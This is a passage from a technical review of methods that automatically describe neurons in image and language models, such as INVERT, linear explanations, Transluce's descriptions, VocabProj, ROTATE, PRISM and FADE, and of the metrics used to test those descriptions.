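Narrow concepts tend to score highest. One neuron was labelled "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which scored 0.96 but describes only 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a broader label, they got one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars. It describes 1.6% of the images and scored 0.82.

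INVERT cannot name a concept missing from its labels, but an auditor who suspects that a network uses the concept can add it. Bykov and colleagues knew that classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection can depend on Chinese watermarks. In one such classifier, INVERT had labelled a neuron "African chameleon". This was the best match on the original list, but it would not have alerted an auditor to the watermark problem. After they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with a score of 0.99. The neuron had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton".

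### Explaining more than the highest activations

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect label a neuron from a small number of images, and Network Dissection labels it from a small share of positions. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect these methods leave out. They ablated the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's output changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A neuron's impact I(x) on an image x is the average of how much it adds to accuracy and how much it reduces the loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers), each as a fraction of the total for the dataset.

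They then sorted the images from the highest activation to the lowest and calculated the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction β:

TI(β) = Σ_top β |I(x)| / Σ_all |I(x)|

If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Most activating images | Share of impact, average over all layers | Share of impact, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images, as in MILAN) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
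| Top 0.2% (100 images, as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about eight times as much as an ordinary image, but there are too few of them to account for much of what the neuron does. The measure may understate their share somewhat, because it adds up tiny changes over thousands of images, and setting a neuron to zero also removes its activation on ordinary images. Still, an explanation that covers 1.5% of a neuron's effect is a weak basis for predicting the model's failures.

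La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, respond by dividing a neuron's activation range into parts and finding a separate logical formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that an explanation with five ranges and 15 concepts in total is hard to read. They also prefer to avoid logical formulas, which treat a neuron as either on or off and so ignore how strongly it responds.

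Their alternative is a linear explanation, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that is better suited to images showing several concepts at once. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has probabilities of 0.9 for snowmobile, 0 for ski and 0.5 for sled, the predicted activation from these terms is 2.50 + 0 + 0.99 = 3.49.

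To find the weights, the software first fits all the concepts to the neuron's activations on 70% of the probe images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Starting from the concepts with the largest weights, it then builds a short list, each time adding the concept that most improves the prediction. It stops at ten concepts, or when another would improve it too little, and fits the final weights using only the listed concepts.

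Because the fit includes every activation level, it can reveal a role that is not visible in the top images. The snowmobile neuron also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations, which the older methods missed. An auditor who knew only the snow label would not think to test the model on dogs.

On images not used for fitting, the SigLIP version's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of neurons in ResNet-50's last block. The correlation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels, 0.12 for Network Dissection's and 0.09 for MILAN's. Another SigLIP model made these predictions from the explanations, which could favour explanations made with SigLIP, but the advantage remained when Oikarinen and Weng used a different kind of model.

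A harder test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and checks whether the network still behaves the same. A perfect explanation scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07, more than three times as much as any earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng show convincingly that labels based on the top images are incomplete, but their linear explanations recover only a small part of what is missing. Because a linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts, it also has trouble with combinations. If a neuron responds only when grass and animals appear together, a weighted sum of "grass" and "animals" would still predict some response to grass alone.

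### Agents that run experiments

All these methods work from a fixed set of images. If a neuron's top images show birds on branches, these methods can't be used to test how it responds when the branch is removed. MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), is a language model with vision that runs its own experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes it as repeatedly designing and running them before settling on a description. MAIA writes code to run each experiment and can use the result to design the next.

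Labelling neurons with MAIA is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a rerun of MAIA with GPT-4o, which is newer than the original model. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. At the lower rate, describing all 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last block would cost about $1,300. The first attempt produced no description for around 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the 100 transformer neurons. Freely available models worked poorly as replacements because they failed to write working code and lost track of the images.

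Later in 2025, a workshop paper presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA built on open-source models. *LINE* (2026) also uses a language model to explain vision neurons iteratively. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes such a loop for an agent that studies parts of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, it analyses the last results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. It stops when it is ready to give a final hypothesis.

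*AnyBottle* suggests a sensible approach: reduce thousands of candidate concepts to a handful before using an agent. An auditor could similarly label every neuron with a method that takes little compute, then use the agent only on neurons with a large effect on the decisions in question. Selecting those neurons by label could exclude any whose first label is misleading, a problem that selecting by relevance or ablation avoids.

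### How much depends on the probe dataset

The probe dataset can change a neuron's label as much as the choice of method can. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, each time with a different part of Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first part and "horse" with the second, and another changed from "tent" to "bus".

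Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the datasets differ in what they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one dataset and 0.5% in the other. A polysemantic neuron could also get two labels because it responds to two concepts, such as tents and buses. But this explains few of the cases, since the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff on the other.

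They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This makes sense for finding out what a neuron learned to respond to, but such a dataset shares the training data's coincidences, just as an ordinary test set does, which is a drawback for an auditor.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can use. They gave 125 online participants explanations that expressed a classifier's outputs as weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants had to identify the concepts in an image and predict which of four classes the model would choose.

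Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when given 8 concepts, and 57% when given 32. Their time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. They predicted the model's choice correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than their ability. When offered between 4 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, but participants were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8. A linear explanation uses at most ten concepts for one neuron, which is within the limit, but an auditor who has to read the explanations of several neurons to understand one decision will soon exceed it.

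## How are neurons in language models described?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces one activation per token. Researchers mostly describe the neurons in the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a neuron may respond to "bank" only if "river" came before it. A description therefore has to cover contexts as well as words, and researchers usually have another language model write it.

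### Explain, predict and score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure. First, GPT-4 receives texts that strongly activate a neuron, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some texts, and predicts each token's activation. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

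Suppose the description is "words about conflict" and the text is "the long war ended". The true activations on the four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 1. The correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where a is a true activation, p is a predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, here 2.5 and 2.75. The numerator is 46.5 and the two sums in the denominator are 43 and 52.75, so r = 46.5/47.6, or about 0.98. If a vaguer description had led to the predictions 0, 8, 8 and 2, the score would be only 0.49. Correlation ignores scale, however. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 1 are all half the true values and would still score a perfect 1.

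OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of them, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports that about 5,203, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. The average score was 0.151. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. But GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did, and the procedure worked worse on larger models.

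A low score doesn't show whether the description is inaccurate, GPT-4 is bad at predicting activations from an accurate description, or the neuron does something that no short phrase can describe. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that high scores may reflect the predicting model's own skill at matching patterns. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found serious faults in even the most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons.

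### Choosing among many candidates

Transluce, a research organisation, improved the procedure and applied it to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. They therefore wrote separate descriptions for the two directions.

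Their most effective change was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 10 to 20 texts that strongly activated a neuron, with the most activating tokens marked. For each of 2,000 sampled neurons, it wrote 50 candidates, each based on a different selection of texts. Scores for the same neuron could vary widely. One neuron responded to texts in English, Russian and Italian with no common subject. A candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

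Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have been too expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict activations. They trained one version on randomly chosen candidates, then a second on the candidates that the first had ranked highest. They scored each description on 20 strongly activating texts that GPT-4o mini had not seen and 5 random texts. The random texts lowered the scores of descriptions that were too broad.

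The best candidates then became training data for GPT-4o mini, to make it write good descriptions more often. The trained version wrote 25 candidates for each neuron in Llama, and the highest-scoring one went into a public database. Without this training, the model would have needed about 150 candidates to match the quality the trained version reached with 50. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, a small fraction of what the agent MAIA costs.

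For comparison with human work, an expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert could see the scores and revise the descriptions, and wrote about three per neuron in an average of 3.6 minutes.

| Model that predicted the activations | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons where the automatic one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
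| Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the fine-tuned model had learned from descriptions much like the automatic ones. The automatic descriptions still score higher there, though by a smaller margin. They also had the advantage of 25 attempts per neuron against the expert's three, and the only expert was one of the researchers. The experiment shows that a search that takes little compute can produce descriptions that predict activations better than those an expert writes in a few minutes. It doesn't show that people learn more from them, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned model may favour descriptions that people find harder to interpret.

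The descriptions also share a weakness with labels based on an image neuron's top nine pictures. They were written, and mostly scored, using texts that activated the neuron most strongly, so they might not cover its lower activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on neurons at these lower activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

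### What a neuron does to the output

The texts that activate a neuron show only part of its role, because they leave out its effect on what the model writes. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. The unit also makes the model more likely to write about war, which a description based only on those sentences would miss. Together, the unit's inputs and its effect on the output suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

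Their method VocabProj reads the output half from the model's weights. When an MLP neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads from and adds to. At the end of the model, a matrix converts this representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next. VocabProj applies the same matrix directly to the neuron's vector:

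s = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, W_U is the final matrix, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model also applies before the matrix. Suppose v is (2, −1) and the matrix has the rows (3, 1) for "war" and (−1, 2) for "peace". Without the rescaling, each unit of the neuron's activation contributes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 to the score of "war" and 2·(−1) − 1·2 = −4 to the score of "peace". GPT-4o mini then writes a description based on the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

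VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and no texts, but it ignores what later layers do with the neuron's contribution. A second method, TokenChange, accounts for later layers by running 32 short texts through the model, once normally and once with the neuron's activation fixed at a high value, and finding the tokens whose scores change most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions capture both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the neuron more on average. In the output test, the researchers had the model write texts while they held the neuron's activation high, a technique known as steering. Another language model then used the description to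 try to pick out these texts from two other sets, each written while a different, randomly chosen neuron was held high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of descriptions based on activating texts and 90% of Transluce's descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange, the two output-based methods. A meaningless description would pass about half the time, so the gap is larger than it may seem. On the output test, the output-based methods did better than descriptions from activating texts, but success rates for MLP layers reached only about 45 to 50%. Descriptions that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, although Transluce's did slightly better on the input test.

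The two kinds of description often differ in content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into learned components instead of using single neurons. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they complemented each other, as with a feature that responded to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For another 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the other, and for 13% there was no clear relation. Both descriptions had passed the tests in every case, so poor descriptions alone can't explain the differences.

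Output-based methods can also reveal features that never activated on any text in the dataset, which researchers had labelled "dead". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens these features affected, they activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. But some roles, such as keeping track of a word's position in the text, are hard to describe with tokens, and VocabProj is less accurate in a model's early layers.

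### Separating the meanings in a neuron's weights

VocabProj gives a single ranking of tokens, which can be hard to read when a neuron is polysemantic. If the neuron's weights promote both tools and colours, the ranking mixes the two groups. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that tries to separate them.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average of the fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If a vector raises the score of one token in a vocabulary of ten by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the kurtosis of these changes is 8.1. If it raises five tokens by 1 and lowers the other five by 1, the kurtosis is 1. Avrahamy and colleagues observed that neurons already known to promote a single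 concept tend to have high kurtosis. In Llama 2 7B, the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

The method starts with a neuron's weight vector w and turns it to find a nearby vector v that affects only a few tokens strongly. It minimises

−λ log(1 + K(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where z is the list of token scores that v produces, K(z) is its kurtosis, and cos(w, v) is 1 when v points in the same direction as w. The constant λ sets the balance between a high kurtosis and staying close to the original weights. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, so that the next channel has to involve different ones. The experiments ran 50 searches per weight vector.

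ROTATE can analyse a neuron's incoming weights as well as its outgoing ones, so it can describe both what activates the neuron and what the neuron outputs. For each input channel, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched the channel's description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more, which happened for 46 to 71% of channels, depending on the model and layer. Components from sparse autoencoders passed 33 to 49% of the time, and random components 17 to 25%. ROTATE did best of the three, but more than a quarter of its channel descriptions failed in every layer tested.

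The researchers also removed single channels from the weights. Removing an input channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts associated with that channel but barely changed it on others. The test partly guarantees this difference, because it assigns each text to the channel that best matches the text's internal representation. The result for outgoing weights is more informative. When the model was prompted to put the weight vector into words, removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

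A language model combines the descriptions of a neuron's input channels into a complete description of the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues compared these complete descriptions with Transluce's and with descriptions based on activating texts plus VocabProj, using 150 neurons from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model received a text that activated the neuron and chose which of two descriptions explained it better. It judged each pair once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if its choice changed.

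ROTATE won more often than each of the other two methods in nearly all the comparisons. Against Transluce, it did best on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where it won 63 to 69% of the time. On the 100 most activating texts from the Pile, a large text collection, it nearly tied with the combination of activating texts and VocabProj. This pattern is plausible because the weights contribute to moderate activations as well as the highest ones.

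However, every text in this contest activated the neuron, so a description that mentions many concepts has more chances to fit a text and isn't penalised for concepts that don't activate the neuron. This may favour ROTATE's descriptions, which combine up to 50 channels. Transluce's own scoring included random texts to penalise such breadth. ROTATE also finds the channels from the weights, without running the model, but the language model that described them saw activating texts as well as tokens.

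### Several descriptions for one neuron

Another way to deal with polysemantic neurons is to sort the texts that activate them into groups before describing them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts spread across the top 1% of a neuron's average activations. A second model converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm divides the texts into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, then describes each group from the 20 texts in it that activate the neuron most.

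One neuron in GPT-2 XL had previously been labelled as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM gave it five descriptions, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words like "a" and "an" before a noun. A conventional description would have had to cover only one of these or be vague enough to cover them all. PRISM also measures how similar a neuron's five descriptions are to one another, and rates the neuron as more polysemantic when they are less similar.

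To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts that matched them. They compared the neuron's activations on these texts with those on control texts, using the same pairwise score as INVERT, where 0.5 is chance.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random groups of random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
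| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of a neuron's five PRISM descriptions scores 0.85, clearly above the 0.65 for the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons. This baseline is a fairer comparison than 0.5 because it also has five chances to find a match. A neuron's five PRISM descriptions average 0.65, so they are much weaker as a set than the best one.

PRISM is better than a single-sentence description at showing an auditor unrelated things that activate the same neuron. But the auditor has more to read and may see divisions that the neuron doesn't make. The algorithm always sorts the texts into five groups, and it does so by what they mean, not by how the neuron responds to them. If a neuron activates on every question mark, the groups might be questions about cooking, sport, law, travel and health. The five descriptions would look very different, and the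 neuron would count as highly polysemantic although it responds to one thing.

### Descriptions in a formal language

Two free-text descriptions of the same behaviour can also use quite different words, which makes it hard to search for duplicates or compare thousands of neurons. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace sentences with expressions in a small formal language. They modelled it on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, and developed it by studying thousands of features in language models.

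| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | A politician's title followed by a surname |

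The language can also express alternatives and mark a part as optional. It resembles Mu and Andreas's formulas for image neurons, except that users can specify word order and aren't limited to a fixed list of labelled concepts.

Boggust and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a short definition of the language and had it describe features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so the accuracy of the expressions for single neurons remains untested. The expressions were about as accurate as free text on several measures of how well a description matches a feature's behaviour. They were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two common ways of generating free-text descriptions.

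Formal descriptions are shorter partly because they leave out detail of doubtful value. One free-text description used 17 words to say that a feature responded to "54" in years, times and other numbers connected with events. The formal version was `[:symbol 54:]`. The formal version is better if the feature responds to every 54, and if the feature responds only to years, an auditor can easily discover the error by testing the model on a price or a house number.

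The fixed grammar also lets researchers study a whole model. Features that do similar things are more likely to receive the same expression, and software can count how many features in each layer respond to exact strings and how many to broad categories. With free text, someone would first have to interpret and sort the descriptions.

The drawback is that anything outside the grammar has to be forced into it or left out. Sarcasm has no characteristic string or word form, so the expression for a neuron that responds to it would probably be a field or context labelled "sarcasm", which is no more exact than the ordinary word. Even `[:field political title:]` doesn't specify whether "Mayor" or "Comrade" counts, so a person or a language model has to decide.

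## How can a neuron description be tested?

A neuron description can include up to three claims. For example, the label "water" on a neuron in an image classifier may mean that the neuron activates when an image shows water, that it activates only on such images, or that it makes the network use water in its decisions. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

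### Precision and recall

The first two claims are a matter of counting. Suppose a neuron in a language model activates on 100 of 1,000 texts. Its description fits 50 of the 1,000, and the neuron activates on 45 of those 50. Precision is the share of fitting texts that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the description:

precision = 45/50 = 0.90

recall = 45/100 = 0.45

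The high precision supports the first claim, since the neuron nearly always activates when the concept is present. The low recall refutes the second, because the description doesn't fit 55 of the texts that activate the neuron. Researchers often combine the two numbers in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.60 here.

A test that uses only the top examples can miss this shortfall. If the 20 texts with the highest activations are all among the 45, a rater will find that the description fits all 20 and will never see the other 55. If all 1,000 texts were in English, the rater would also have to accept "English text" as a description, although its precision would be only 0.10.

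Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than treating the description as a prediction about the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the choice arbitrary, but anyone comparing results across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

### Errors in OpenAI's most confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 of the descriptions with a correlation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such descriptions, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000.

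To measure precision, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

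The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00, so OpenAI's descriptions contain information about their neurons. But the tested descriptions were the best of more than 300,000, and they still missed half of the activating tokens.

Some errors suggest what the neuron really responds to. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to activate on days without "on" before them. Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on big ones. More often, the unexplained inputs formed a coherent concept unrelated to the description.

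Huang and colleagues also show how a faulty description can get a high correlation score. OpenAI computed the score on five strongly activating texts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A precision test would include "2001" by design, and the description would score 0.50.

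Testing the third claim requires an intervention. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-2 XL solves without error, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They ran the model on one such sentence, recorded the activations of the neurons being tested, and inserted them into a run on the same sentence with a different country. If the neurons carry the location, the answer should change to the first country's capital.

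They did this for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Since many neurons have similar descriptions, they ranked neurons by how confidently OpenAI's method had assigned them the concept and replaced growing fractions of a layer. On most tasks, the top-ranked neurons changed the answer as expected about as often as randomly chosen neurons did. The top-ranked neurons for numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept's tokens in the test prompts. Choosing neurons using the test prompts gave that last group an advantage, but its results show that there was an effect to find. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.

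Vague wording makes all these tests harder. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron it describes activates on a question mark, it isn't clear whether the description was wrong.

### Generated images and known functions

For image neurons, CoSy gives the neuron's label to an image generator as a prompt, then compares the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with those on ordinary photographs. One score is the difference between the average activations. The other, also used by INVERT, is the fraction of pairs in which the picture with the concept activates the neuron more. CoSy can test an unusual label as easily as a common one because nobody has to collect or label images of the concept.

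However, the comparison mostly tests the first claim. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs and its label is "dalmatian". Of 1,000 ordinary photographs, 20 show dogs. A generated image of a dalmatian activates the neuron more than the 980 photographs without dogs and ties with the other 20. If each tie counts as half, the pairwise score is (980 + 10)/1,000 = 0.99, the same as the correct label "dog" would get.

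FIND (2023), a benchmark for methods that describe functions, uses functions whose correct descriptions are already known, so researchers can check a method's answers against them. A function that someone wrote may be tidier than a neuron that acquired its role in training, so a method may do better on the benchmark than on real neurons.

### Four scores in place of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *FADE* that any single score misses some of the ways a description can fail, so their framework for language models uses four scores.

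| Score | What it compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written from the description and random natural texts | The description is too imprecise to produce activating texts, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts with and without the concept | The concept makes little difference to the activation |
| Purity | The same natural texts, with attention to the highest activations | Other concepts activate the neuron as well |
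| Faithfulness | The model's output at different settings of the neuron | The neuron does not steer the model towards the concept |

For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates each natural text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the software discards the texts rated 1. The texts come from the top of the neuron's range and from lower down. Clarity and responsiveness then both use

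G = |2P − 1|

where P is the pairwise score. Chance, at P = 0.5, becomes 0. The absolute value means that a neuron whose activation reliably falls when the concept appears also counts as responding to it.

Purity is the average precision:

AP = Σ_j (r_j − r_(j−1)) p_j

The sum goes through the texts from highest to lowest activation. At each position j, r_j is the share of all concept texts that appear in the first j texts, and p_j is the share of those j texts that express the concept. Suppose a neuron has the description "football", and 10 of 1,000 texts are about football. Ten recipes activate it most, then the ten football texts, then everything else. Each football text activates the neuron more than 980 of the 990 non-football texts do, so P is 0.99 and responsiveness is 0.98. But the first football text is eleventh, where p is 1/11, and the last is twentieth, where p is 1/2. Purity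 is the average of p over the ten football texts, which is 0.33, so the recipes lower purity much more than responsiveness.

A description can fail on clarity alone. For example, one feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", and its description was "belt". This description scored high on responsiveness and purity when tested on natural texts, but texts written about belts in general didn't activate the feature.

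Faithfulness tests the causal claim. The model continues random texts while the software multiplies the neuron's activation by a range of factors, some of them negative. A language model then judges how many continuations express the concept. The score is

max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

where R_0 is the share with the neuron switched off and R_max is the highest share at any factor. If these are 10% and 40%, faithfulness is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. Picking the best of several factors will also pick up some luck, so a small positive value means little.

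Puri and colleagues applied FADE to Transluce's descriptions of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Many descriptions with high correlation scores had low purity. The top 10% by correlation scored only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. The researchers' own descriptions scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. However, these descriptions had an advantage because the researchers had used FADE to refine the prompts that produced them. Boggust and colleagues later used all four FADE scores to compare their formal expressions with free text.

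### Which scores notice a wrong description?

A score is only useful if it falls when the description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this for 18 scores. They observed that nearly all tests of what activates a neuron compare two lists, one with the neuron's activation on each input and one with a label for whether the concept is present in that input. The tests differ in who supplies the labels and in the formula used to compare the two lists.

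The motivating example is a neuron that activates on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a recall of 1, and "dog" has a precision of 1. Of the three metrics, only IoU, which Network Dissection uses, is 1 for "pet" and lower for the other two descriptions.

The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with the right concept for a neuron and randomly deletes half of its positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should drop in both tests. To pass, it had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons from image and language models and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.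 The table gives results for real neurons.

| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when there are extra labels | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | People judging a neuron's top images |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Tests with generated images |
| Pairwise score | 52.8% | 100.0% | INVERT, CoSy |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | CoSy |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | OpenAI |
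| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Linear explanations |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Network Dissection |

Five scores passed: correlation on evenly sampled inputs, IoU, F1, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs. Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. If a neuron activates on 10 of 100,000 texts and the description wrongly covers 10 more, the description is still correct for 99.99% of the texts. IoU excludes texts that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, so the 10 errors lower it from 1 to 0.5.

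This helps explain several results. INVERT tends to select narrow concepts, as expected from a score that tolerates missing labels. OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts makes correlation behave more like recall, which is consistent with the modest F1 scores of its most confident descriptions. Transluce's scoring relied even more on top texts. Oversampling top texts is acceptable if the calculation gives them proportionally less weight.

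The researchers did not include FADE in the 19 studies they analysed, but its clarity and responsiveness measures are rescaled pairwise scores, so they should also tolerate narrow descriptions. Purity corresponds to a score the researchers considered borderline. That score passed on real neurons and failed only for simulated neurons that activate on about half of all inputs.

Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, even though adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested how well each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, mainly for output neurons, whose concepts are known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. Precision reached 0.80 despite failing a sanity check, so a score that fails a check can still be informative when the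 wrong candidates are easy to reject. Hidden neurons may behave differently from output neurons.

### Matching descriptions with evidence

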